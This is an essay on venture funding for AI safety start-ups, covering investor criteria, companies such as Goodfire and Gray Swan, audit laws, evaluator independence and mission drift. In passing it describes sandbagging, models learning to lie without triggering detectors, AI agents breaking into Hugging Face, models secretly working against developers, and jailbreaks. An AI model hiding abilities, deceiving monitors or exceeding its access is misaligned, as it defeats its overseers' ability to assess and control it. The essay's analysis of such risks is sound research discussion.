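The promise applies only as far as it is consistent with the firms' duties to their own investors, and each firm decides which companies the promise covers. Even a strict exclusion removes only the worst cases. A stone-carving company would easily pass Ralston's test on weapons, but that would not make it a safety company.

Another approach is to look at the founders. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that he wants people who have made sacrifices for the work, such as leaving a well-paid career. He also likes founders who think about how their company is governed, for example by appointing independent directors with a record of caring about social consequences. He hesitates to discuss his criteria in public because good founders are good at telling investors what they want to hear. He admits that some of his judgement is based on the "vibe".

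Past sacrifices are a reasonable test of sincerity because they are harder to fake than enthusiasm. The test has probably become less reliable as AI companies have become more valuable, because leaving a good job to start one may now be the way to make more money. It also doesn't show whether the product works. McCormick checks competence separately. For a secure data centre, he would much rather back someone with 20 years in the intelligence services than a 25-year-old former product manager. Even a sincere and competent founder can build something that does little for safety.

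That leaves the product itself. A fund can ask for a written account of how the product would reduce risk, often called a theory of change, and Seldon Labs gives its companies guidance on this. Take a hypothetical company whose software watches AI agents in banks and stops them when they exceed their permissions. Its theory would need to establish that:

1. the software catches dangerous behaviour, and will keep doing so as agents become more capable
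2. enough organisations will use it
3. serious harm would otherwise start in those organisations
4. they would not have bought something equally good from someone else

A bank's agents can lose a lot of money, so the software is useful. But if the worst dangers come from agents inside a frontier developer, or from criminals who would never install the software, the theory fails at the third step. The founders might answer that sales to banks will pay for a version that developers can use. Having that claim in writing lets an investor check it a year later.

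The theory should also cover what happens if the product succeeds. McCormick says that insurance for AI agents removes much of the friction that makes large companies hesitate to use them. If insurers' standards halved the risk from each agent but companies then used three times as many, the expected number of accidents would rise by 50 per cent. The insurance could still be worthwhile, because more agents also bring more benefits. But a fund that wants to reduce total risk has to ask whether the product would do that, as well as whether it makes each agent safer.

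Checks before investing cannot guarantee what a company will do five years later. Seldon Labs lists mission drift, a gradual move away from a company's founding purpose, among the most likely ways its programme could fail. It warns that some companies may abandon safety-critical problems despite its guidance, which would leave competent teams with "lower impact density". A fund that owns 1 per cent of a company can complain about this but do little else unless the founders agreed to stronger protections at the start.

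### Criteria and results

Mythos and Ralston have published what they look for. Seldon has published its aims and expected failures, and answered questions about them publicly on Manifund. McCormick is reluctant to publish more, for good reason, but this makes Halcyon's selection harder for outsiders to judge.

These organisations' results are harder to find than their criteria, and the figures they announce mostly count companies and the money those companies later raised. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon had started 16 organisations and helped them raise about $250 million in two years. His profile on Founder Lodge gives more than 20 organisations and over $300 million. Seldon Labs reports that the teams in its first group raised more than $10 million.

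Such totals show that other investors liked the companies, but not that the companies reduced any risk or that the organisation reporting the total made a difference. Suppose a start-up has an 80 per cent chance of raising $5 million without an accelerator and a 90 per cent chance with one. If the start-up raises the money, the accelerator can report $5 million in follow-on funding, although its help increased the expected amount by only $500,000.

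The totals also overlap. Lucid Computing is in the portfolios of Halcyon, Juniper and Lionheart and was in Seldon's first group. If all four reported the money it raised, adding their figures would count that money four times.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked Seldon what difference it had made to its first companies. Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in their rounds. That is less than 6 per cent of the $10 million, but it is a much better measure of the difference Seldon made. He also claimed that Seldon had made Workshop Labs' funding round possible, helped companies write a safety purpose into their legal form, and blocked an investor who might have had a 40 per cent chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. The 40 per cent figure is a guess about what would have happened if the investor had not been blocked. The claim about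 Workshop Labs has some support because, according to Kran, the company itself reported Seldon's effect on its round.

McCormick almost never uses the phrase "AI safety" when he describes these companies to larger investors. When he instead says they make models more reliable or insure businesses against AI mistakes, well-known venture firms are eager to invest. That is good for the founders, but it makes it less clear how much a safety-focused fund adds, since those companies may not need one for long. Such a fund is more likely to matter before anyone has a product to show, when a small cheque or a career grant can determine whether the company starts.

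## What safety companies sell, and which safety work investors pass over

AI safety companies have two main groups of customers. A few frontier developers pay for tests of their models, and many more ordinary businesses pay to stop the AI systems they use from leaking data or exceeding their permissions. Most of the money seems to be in selling to the second group, and companies that start by selling to developers tend to move towards it.

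| Product | Examples | Likely buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that try to make a model misbehave | Gray Swan, Alice | Frontier developers, then other businesses |
| Monitoring and control of AI systems in use | WitnessAI, Neo | Businesses that deploy AI |
| Interpretability, or finding out what happens inside a model | Goodfire | Developers and scientific institutions |
| Hardware verification, or checking where AI chips are and what they are running | Lucid Computing | Chip owners who must prove something to a government or customer |
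| Insurance and standards for AI agents | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Businesses that sell or use agents |

Hardware verification has the least obvious buyer. A data centre's owner gains little from proving that nobody has moved its chips or trained a forbidden model on them, unless someone with power over the owner demands the proof.

### Goodfire

Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out which parts of a neural network correspond to which ideas, so that people can predict or change the network's behaviour. A network contains a huge number of learned values, and its developers don't know what most of them do.

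Eric Ho had founded the recruiting company RippleMatch before Halcyon offered him a career grant. RippleMatch's founding engineer, Dan Balsam, joined him at Goodfire, as did Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's interpretability team. When Goodfire announced its first funding round, it was a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit, and it listed reducing catastrophic risks among its aims.

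| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures, Juniper, Mythos |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Juniper, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire's last funding round valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire reached that valuation in under two years, and it is close to the $1.4 billion that the hypothetical $30 million fund needed from each of its three successes.

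A tool for inspecting the most advanced models might have only five customers, so Goodfire looked for other customers. Its platform is used mainly for designing models and for science. Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability during training. It also examined the internals of a model that the biotechnology company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data, and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu credited Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from Arc's DNA model, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025).

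The Alzheimer's result may be very valuable, but it is medical research. It matters for safety because it gives investors a reason to fund methods that could also help people understand dangerous models.

Some of the money reaches basic research. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neural networks look opaque mostly because researchers have used poor tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his example of a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which he now thinks detects pointy objects. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

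Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that the method would give a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with others. The method has also not yet been shown to work on frontier models, which are far larger than GPT-2 XL. The work is much closer to pure research than the usual venture-funded product is.

Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, an unofficial reference page, reports a dispute about the company's move into training models. If researchers find a signal that appears inside a model when it lies, and then train the model until the signal disappears, the model may have stopped lying or may have learned to lie without producing the signal. The signal's absence is then weaker evidence of honesty. Goodfire argues that intervening directly on a model's internals gives people more precise control over what it learns. Both the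 concern and Goodfire's argument could be right, and keeping some detectors out of training would help show whether the model had stopped lying.

### Gray Swan and Alice

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University by Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, who spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. On 28 May 2026 the company announced a $40 million Series A led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Other investors included Snowflake Ventures, Samsung Next and Hudson River Trading.

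Gray Swan (2026) says it has more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It also says that the system cards of 11 recent frontier models cite its work. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.

The company sells three connected products:

- Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models
- Shade, an AI agent that runs similar attacks automatically, including before a customer releases a system
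- Cygnal, which watches a system in use and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules

Arena has produced over a million examples of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train Shade and Cygnal. Testing developers' models gives Gray Swan data and a reputation that help it sell to banks and software companies. Its investors need that second market because even five developers each paying $2 million a year would bring in only $10 million.

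Gray Swan claimed to have more access to the leading developers than any other AI security company. Three months later, Alice (2026) claimed to work with eight of the ten leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic and Google. Both claims come from press releases, and neither company says how much work it does for each developer.

Alice started in 2018 as ActiveFence, which tracked fraud, extremism and coordinated manipulation on large online platforms. It now uses the data it gathered on that abuse to attack AI models before release and monitor them afterwards. In August 2026 it raised $140 million in a round led by Apax Digital, bringing its total funding to $280 million.

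Alice says its annual recurring revenue is approaching $100 million, which shows that abuse prevention can be a large business. That figure includes its work protecting platforms such as TikTok and Amazon, which it still does, and Alice does not report how much comes from AI safety. Alice also had customers and data before the AI market existed, whereas a new testing company would start without them.

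### The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents and insures businesses against the agents' failures. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026), a trade blog, reported in September that AIUC had raised a $40 million Series A, bringing its total to $55 million.

Selling safety audits and insurance together makes sense because insurance gives businesses a reason to pay for an audit. Suppose a shop's AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more. If an audit and the resulting repairs halve the risk, the insurer can cut its price by about $50,000. The shop should be willing to pay up to that amount each year for the audit and repairs, even if it has no interest in AI safety.

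Insurance can also make businesses careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by making customers bear part of each loss, charging more for risky behaviour, monitoring customers and refusing to cover the worst customers. Trout points out that insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness, and that the record in other industries is mixed. Some insurers have paid for safety research and spread good practices, while others have underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged them to meet requirements only on paper.

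Catastrophes are harder to insure. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses $10 million whether the accident costs $10 million or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for research that would reduce a $10 billion accident to a $10 million one.

Trout, who works at AIUC, thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophic risks, but that the market is unlikely to do this on its own. Insurance policies typically exclude these risks. He suggests a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A developer could not comply by setting up its own insurer. His argument implies that the insurance AIUC can sell without such a law will mostly reduce ordinary business losses.

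### Security budgets, public pressure and audit laws

Developers buy outside tests partly because they want to find flaws before the public does. Unless a law requires these tests, they can choose not to buy them. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, the system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without disclosing them, but a testing company cannot build a business on customers who may decide they don't need outside tests.

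Corporate security departments are much steadier customers. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) estimates that security spending has grown about three times as fast as the world economy over the past 20 years. A start-up selling protection for AI agents can ask for part of an existing security budget, while one selling research on deception has to persuade somebody to create a new budget.

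*For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also turning cyber defence into a major line of business. The infrastructure company Modal already uses their models in place of some of its outside security consultants. A start-up in this market may therefore depend on a developer for its models, sell to that developer and compete with it. One founder said that many of the flaws AI tools repair are in older systems, and Dotan and colleagues infer that demand could fall again once businesses have fixed them.

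Public pressure has increased demand too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November OpenAI let four outside organisations into its laboratories to assess its safety work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US president and six technology companies. In the same week, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. A developer that fears lawsuits has more reason to pay for evidence that it was careful.

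Audit laws go further by making the purchase compulsory. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough audit costs $3 million, saves the developer $1 million in failures and spares everyone else $10 million in harm. Without a legal requirement, the developer would lose $2 million by buying the audit, so it doesn't buy one. If the law sets a $5 million fine for skipping the audit, and the chance of enforcement is 80 per cent, the average penalty is $4 million, which is more than the $2 million loss. The developer now buys the audit, and the auditor can show investors a paying customer.

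The public still gets most of the benefit, but the developer has to pay for it and has a reason to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. If a $300,000 audit that finds nothing also counts, the developer would rather pay $300,000 than $2 million. The law therefore needs to specify what auditors must examine and who qualifies as an auditor. California's auditor registry addresses the question of who qualifies. A registry doesn't create demand by itself, but it helps buyers find auditors, and the threat of removal can give auditors a reason to do honest work.

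Even a good audit law may create too small a market for venture funds. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, total sales would be $30 million. Valued at ten times sales, all the auditors together would be worth $300 million, far less than the $1.4 billion that the hypothetical fund needs from a single company. Audits might better suit an ordinary professional firm, or a start-up that uses its work for developers to attract other customers, as Gray Swan does.

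### How investors spread their money

By late July 2026, start-ups that combined AI and security had raised $855 million in more than 150 seed rounds that year, which put them on pace for a record. ChinaTechNews' *Venture Capital & Startup Funding Roundup, July 28, 2026* (2026) attributes the figure to the data company Crunchbase. The average round was therefore less than $5.7 million. Alice's August round equalled about a sixth of the $855 million.

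None of the $855 million has to go to work on catastrophic risk. A company counts in the category if it uses AI to protect ordinary computers or protects ordinary businesses from their AI systems. ChinaTechNews gives two examples from that week. Act Security, which limits what people, software and AI agents can reach in a company's cloud systems, announced $60 million across two rounds. Hush Security raised $30 million to manage the digital identities and permissions of AI agents and other software. Another company, Cylake, provides AI-based security that runs entirely inside the customer's own systems, according to Greylock's *Introducing Cylake*.

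These products can prevent expensive break-ins, and some could also limit the damage from an agent that acts against its owner's wishes. But a company could succeed completely in this category without making a frontier model any less likely to help someone build a biological weapon.

Software Strategies Blog used Crunchbase data to examine 175 AI security companies that raised Series A, B or C rounds in 2024 and 2025, and put the funding for securing AI and language models at $414 million. *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding* (2026) reports that companies in Crunchbase's broader security and privacy categories raised $10.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The two figures cover different periods and funding stages, so they can't be used to calculate a share, but it seems clear that protecting AI models is a small part of the security business.

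Most venture money also goes to a few large companies. Rounds of at least $100 million took 81 per cent of all venture dollars in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of cybersecurity seed rounds fell slightly, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). The figures come from DataTribe, which invests in young cybersecurity companies. The fall in seed rounds is compatible with a record year for AI security start-ups if they are replacing other security start-ups.

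### What researchers would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which technical work on AI reliability and security deserved more money. They invited 515 people, most of whom had written relevant papers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They divided the field into 105 areas and encouraged participants to rate only those they knew.

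Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings.

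| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
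| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area's score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have come third. The survey's list of the 15 most promising areas was supposed to include only those averaging at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two fall short on tractability. The high rating for hidden abilities is more reliable because 16 people contributed to it, though they may have favoured their own field.

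Investors and these researchers both see value in monitoring AI agents, and WitnessAI, Neo, Hush and Gray Swan all sell some version of it. But a product that monitors a bank's agents may not work on a much more capable model inside a frontier developer, and investors have less reason to care about monitoring those models because it has so few buyers.

Forecasts of new AI abilities are harder to sell because they are most useful when governments and rival developers can all read them. Philanthropists pay for much of this work. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave a grant to Epoch AI. Tests for biological dangers are hard to sell for a similar reason, although developers and governments buy some of them.

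A model might deliberately perform badly on a test to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers are the most obvious customers for tests that detect this, but they may prefer not to know the results. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can have an incentive to understate what its model can do in order to meet regulatory standards. Developers do fund some research on sandbagging, but an investor would be unwise to rely on demand from them.

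Venture money may have an advantage in some areas that respondents thought important but too hard for a $10 million programme. Access control and interface hardening scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and model weight security scored 4.50 and 3.25. Investors regularly put more than $10 million into a single security company, and many businesses need better access control. How much this helps AI safety depends on whether products for those businesses also work inside frontier developers.

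Investors pass over theoretical machine learning research, and the survey's respondents also ranked it near the bottom, partly because they were asked about progress within two years. A funder willing to wait longer could reasonably rank the areas differently. The survey also took place before the AI security incidents of 2026, which may have changed some respondents' minds.

### When ordinary security takes the name of safety

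WitnessAI raised $58 million to help companies monitor and control their use of AI. One of its investors, the actor Ashton Kutcher, predicted that WitnessAI would become the standard for "safe, secure enterprise AI", according to the Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026), which drew its information from the company. He also said that doubt about the technology was the main barrier to businesses adopting it.

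"Safe" here mostly means that a business can use AI without security or compliance trouble. That is a good product, but there is a problem if a philanthropist or government counts the $58 million as money for preventing catastrophes and decides that the field needs less help. The CODEW likewise puts AIUC's round under "AI Safety", although insuring a refund agent has little to do with severe harm as the survey defines it.

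Some of these products address AI safety as well as ordinary security. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by breaking into computer systems, and tools that restrict an agent's access could help stop such attacks. Neo, which looks for stray AI agents inside companies, raised $100 million (Gerut, 2026, *Neo raises $100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents*). Forgotten agents that keep running are a safety concern, even if most of them only waste money or expose data.

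A funder can compare safety products by asking what would happen if each worked perfectly. If WitnessAI stopped every leak at every customer, businesses would lose fewer secrets, whereas a test that reliably caught models hiding dangerous abilities would let developers avoid releasing those models. Both may deserve investment, but a funder who cares about catastrophic risk should value the test much more. Companies that do safety work may also not be labelled that way, since McCormick avoids the phrase "AI safety" when he presents Halcyon's companies to larger investors.

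### What happens when a larger company buys the start-up

Security companies have good reasons to buy start-ups. PitchBook finds that sellers with products in only one or two categories struggle to reach lasting scale or keep their prices up, and customers often prefer to buy several products from one supplier. In the first quarter of 2026, CrowdStrike bought SGNL for a reported $740 million and Palo Alto Networks bought Koi for a reported $400 million, according to Crunchbase (2026). SGNL manages who can access a company's systems, and Koi protects devices that run AI agents.

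The sales of SGNL and Koi are weak evidence of what happens to safety research after an acquisition, because both companies sold fairly conventional security. Cisco's 2024 purchase of Robust Intelligence is more relevant, since that start-up tested AI models for weaknesses. Cisco built the start-up's technology into a product called AI Defense. More businesses can now buy the tests, but Cisco decides which research continues and what to publish.

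A frontier developer that bought a safety company could do more good and more harm. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire while OpenAI was investigating its security breaches. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation.

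OpenAI and Goodfire did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an account of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have given Goodfire's researchers more computing power and much better access to its models. But Anthropic and Google would probably have stopped letting a rival's employees examine theirs, and OpenAI could have kept useful methods to itself. In this case, Goodfire's commercial interest in having several customers also kept its methods available to several developers. That may not last if someone offers a higher price, because Goodfire's investors eventually need to sell their shares.

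### When the developer pays for its own test

A developer that wants to fix its model benefits from hiring a strict tester. If Gray Swan finds a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can repair them before release. A conflict of interest arises when the developer also uses the result to reassure customers or regulators, because it then benefits from a favourable report and the tester wants to be hired again. A tester with five equally large customers would lose a fifth of its sales if an unfavourable report drove one of them away.

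Developers use Gray Swan's tests internally and also cite them in system cards. Kolter, its co-founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Outsiders therefore have to take more on trust than they would with a tester that had no such ties, though these ties don't show that Gray Swan has softened a result.

Developers can influence testers without paying them, because they control access. OpenAI's four outside assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Under the terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

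The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

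Goodfire's position is more complicated than that of the other three. It will monitor training runs and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. It negotiated with OpenAI over a possible sale in the months before the programme began, and Anthropic owns a small stake after investing $1 million in 2025. Goodfire may be the best company for the job, but its reports would be easier to trust if someone else could check them.

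Public testers such as the UK's AISI have no financial reason to please developers, but they depend on them too. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

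An audit law could fix part of this problem if a public body chose the auditor and collected the fee from the developer. The auditor would then no longer lose business by reporting bad news. The auditor would also need a legal right to see the final model, speak to staff without the developer's permission and publish its conclusions. A law that only requires developers to hire someone would give testing companies more customers but still let those customers decide what the testers can see.

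## Whether commercial returns and safety goals conflict

Commercial returns and safety goals align when a product protects the people who pay for it. They conflict when safer work costs the customer more, sells less or has to be given away. Advocates of for-profit safety work think the two overlap enough to support a large industry. Critics think that as a company grows, its commercial interests will tend to override its safety goals.

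### The case for safety companies

The simplest argument for venture capital is that it can provide more money. Goodfire raised $207 million from investors in about 18 months, while Redwood Research got a little over $70 million for two years from the field's largest philanthropic funder. Most safety nonprofits depend on a handful of donors, as the collapse of FTX showed, but a company with growing sales can usually find another investor if one loses interest.

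Sales also show whether anyone wants the product. A research group can spend years on a tool that nobody uses, as long as its funders like the idea, whereas a company finds out much sooner because its customers stop paying. Some of what critics call mission drift may therefore be founders discovering that their original plan was wrong.

Companies can offer shares to help attract engineers who would otherwise join a frontier developer. Half a per cent of a company that sells for $500 million is worth $2.5 million. Founders who get rich can then fund more safety work, though this money is uncertain because pledges like those of the Anthropic founders can be revoked.

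Finally, companies can get safety methods into use. An instruction to an AI agent often passes through several firms' software before the agent does anything, and each firm can check it. A firm that supplies one of those checks can improve it for every customer at once, whereas a method published in a paper reaches a business only if that business reads the paper and builds the tool. A government can also require a safeguard more easily if businesses can already buy it.

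Ralston compares AI safety to aviation and cybersecurity. Decades of safety work let about five billion passengers a year board aeroplanes without much worry, and cybersecurity, which he calls a $300 billion industry, made people willing to do business online. But airlines also had regulators and public accident investigators, so aviation supports spending on safety more than it supports leaving safety to start-ups.

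Ralston thinks the gravest dangers are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". His examples are misaligned systems that threaten human existence, surveillance that keeps authoritarian governments in power, and the loss of a shared sense of what is real. This is a big concession from someone who runs a safety fund, since misaligned systems are the main reason many people work on AI safety. He still claims that companies can deal with many lesser dangers, and that some of their tools may help with the worst ones.

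### Customers pay for their own protection

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a business uses AI agents that occasionally do something harmful. Without monitoring, the harm costs the business $400,000 a year and other people $2 million. Two monitors are for sale at the same price, which these figures exclude. The strict one stops 95 per cent of the harm but slows the agents down, costing the business $300,000 a year in lost work. The loose one stops 70 per cent and costs $50,000 a year in lost work.

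| | Cost to the business | Harm to other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | $400,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Loose monitor | $170,000 | $600,000 | $770,000 |
| Strict monitor | $320,000 | $100,000 | $420,000 |

The business buys the loose monitor, although the strict one would be better for society as a whole. The company that makes the strict one loses the sale, which gives it a reason to loosen its product.

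Still, the loose monitor prevents $1.4 million of harm to people who paid nothing for it. Advocates of safety companies can fairly say that this is much better than a research paper on strict monitoring that no business uses. But outsiders benefit only because the same actions that hurt them also hurt the business. If the agents hurt only outsiders, the business would buy neither monitor unless a law or the threat of a lawsuit gave it a reason to.

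Sales measure how much a product is worth to its buyer, which may not match how much it improves safety. Advocates of venture funding reply that grants have a similar problem, because they measure how much a project appeals to a grantmaker. Researchers learn which topics get funded and which papers conferences accept, and write their proposals accordingly. A nonprofit whose research nobody uses can also keep renewing its grant without anyone noticing that it has failed.

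This is a good reply, but the two problems are not equally bad. A grantmaker who funds useless safety research has made a mistake and would want to know about it, whereas better information would not change a business's decision to buy the loose monitor, because that decision was not a mistake. Grantmakers could also apply some of the market's discipline by asking who has used a group's earlier work.

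A start-up's failure is easier to see than a nonprofit's, but it can be hard to interpret. It shows that customers would not pay enough to sustain the company. The research may have been useless, or it may have mainly protected people who were not customers.

### Secrecy and faster AI

A company that publishes its methods helps its competitors. Founders who hope to sell their company to a frontier developer have even more reason not to publish, because a developer will pay more for knowledge that its rivals lack.

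The usual reply, that secret safety research is better than none, is true when the company brings new people and money into the field. If its researchers would otherwise have worked at a nonprofit and published everything, the public loses access to their findings.

Companies sometimes give important work away. Volvo let other carmakers use its patented three-point seat belt, which has saved a very large number of lives. But Volvo could still make money by selling cars. A start-up whose only product was the seat belt would have found it much harder to give the design away.

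Another objection is that safety tools speed up the development of more powerful AI. A more reliable model is worth more to customers, and the extra sales help pay for the next model. Goodfire's work on hallucinations, for example, makes models both more truthful and more appealing as products. Some critics go further and argue that AI's visible failures are useful because they slow adoption and keep the public worried.

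Advocates answer that a small safety company adds almost nothing to what developers already spend on making models more capable. They also think that money and rivalry drive the race between developers, so it would continue without better safety tools. This argument is convincing for a company that monitors agents in banks. It is less convincing for one that finds better ways to train frontier models, because a good idea there can matter far more than its cost suggests, and it fails for a safety company that becomes a frontier developer itself.

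### How a company drifts

A company can drift from its mission even if everyone there still cares about safety. Suppose a start-up sells the strict monitor from the example above. Businesses like the demonstration but won't accept the delays. With nine months of cash left, the founders offer a faster version without the slowest checks, and it sells. Those sales attract new investors, and the company hires people to increase them. Two years later, its best engineers are working on making the agents faster.

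At each step, the alternative was to lay off colleagues and tell investors, some of whom may be friends or relatives, that their money was gone. Founders in this position will find it easy to believe that the new product still reduces risk, and sometimes they will be right. They can check this partly by asking whether they would have started a company to sell that product for the sake of safety.

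Something similar happened in microfinance, which provides small loans and other financial services to poor people. Grants and cheap loans funded the first lenders, and ordinary investors joined once the business looked profitable. When the highly profitable lender Banco Compartamos went public in 2007, investors wanted far more shares than it was offering, and critics accused it of compromising its social mission. *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing*, by Paul Brest and Kelly Born in Stanford Social Innovation Review, recounts this criticism and warns that such lenders may turn away the neediest borrowers or adopt predatory practices. It adds that the danger is greatest when a company grows and takes on investors who don't share its mission.

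The article also describes a fund that tried to prevent drift by changing its own incentives. Vox Capital invested in Sautil, a Brazilian company that sells employers information about free public health benefits for their staff. Sautil could make more money from employers with well-paid staff, so Vox tied its own share of the profits partly to how well Sautil served low-income workers. An AI safety fund could do the same, but it would need a good measure of safety. It could count how many frontier developers use a company's tool, but that would not show whether the tool works.

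### Anthropic's record

Anthropic is the most prominent company to have started with a safety mission and raised very large sums from investors. Its founders told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that they had started it "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They gave this account years after founding the company, in a document meant to sell shares.

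In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Later that year, Anthropic did pause some of its work. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error).

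Profit could explain the February decision, since a long pause would have reduced Anthropic's sales. Competition could explain it just as well. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors carried on, similar models would still arrive slightly later, perhaps from less careful developers. A nonprofit developer that believed this might have dropped the promise too. However, the argument is very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. It can also justify almost anything while a rival is close behind, so the promise offers little protection when people need it most.

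The August pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the drift claim, in which a company stops making any sacrifices for safety once enough money is involved. But they were short and covered only part of Anthropic's work. They may also have served its commercial interests, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety incidents could bring regulation and damage its reputation. A long pause that cost Anthropic a lot of money, made without pressure from a scandal or regulator, would be better evidence.

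Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

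Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, roughly six times its cash. Anthropic could afford to stop selling for a few weeks, but a pause of a year or two would make those commitments very hard to meet. Spending commitments like these can take away much of a company's freedom to pause, even if its shareholders never ask it to compromise on safety.

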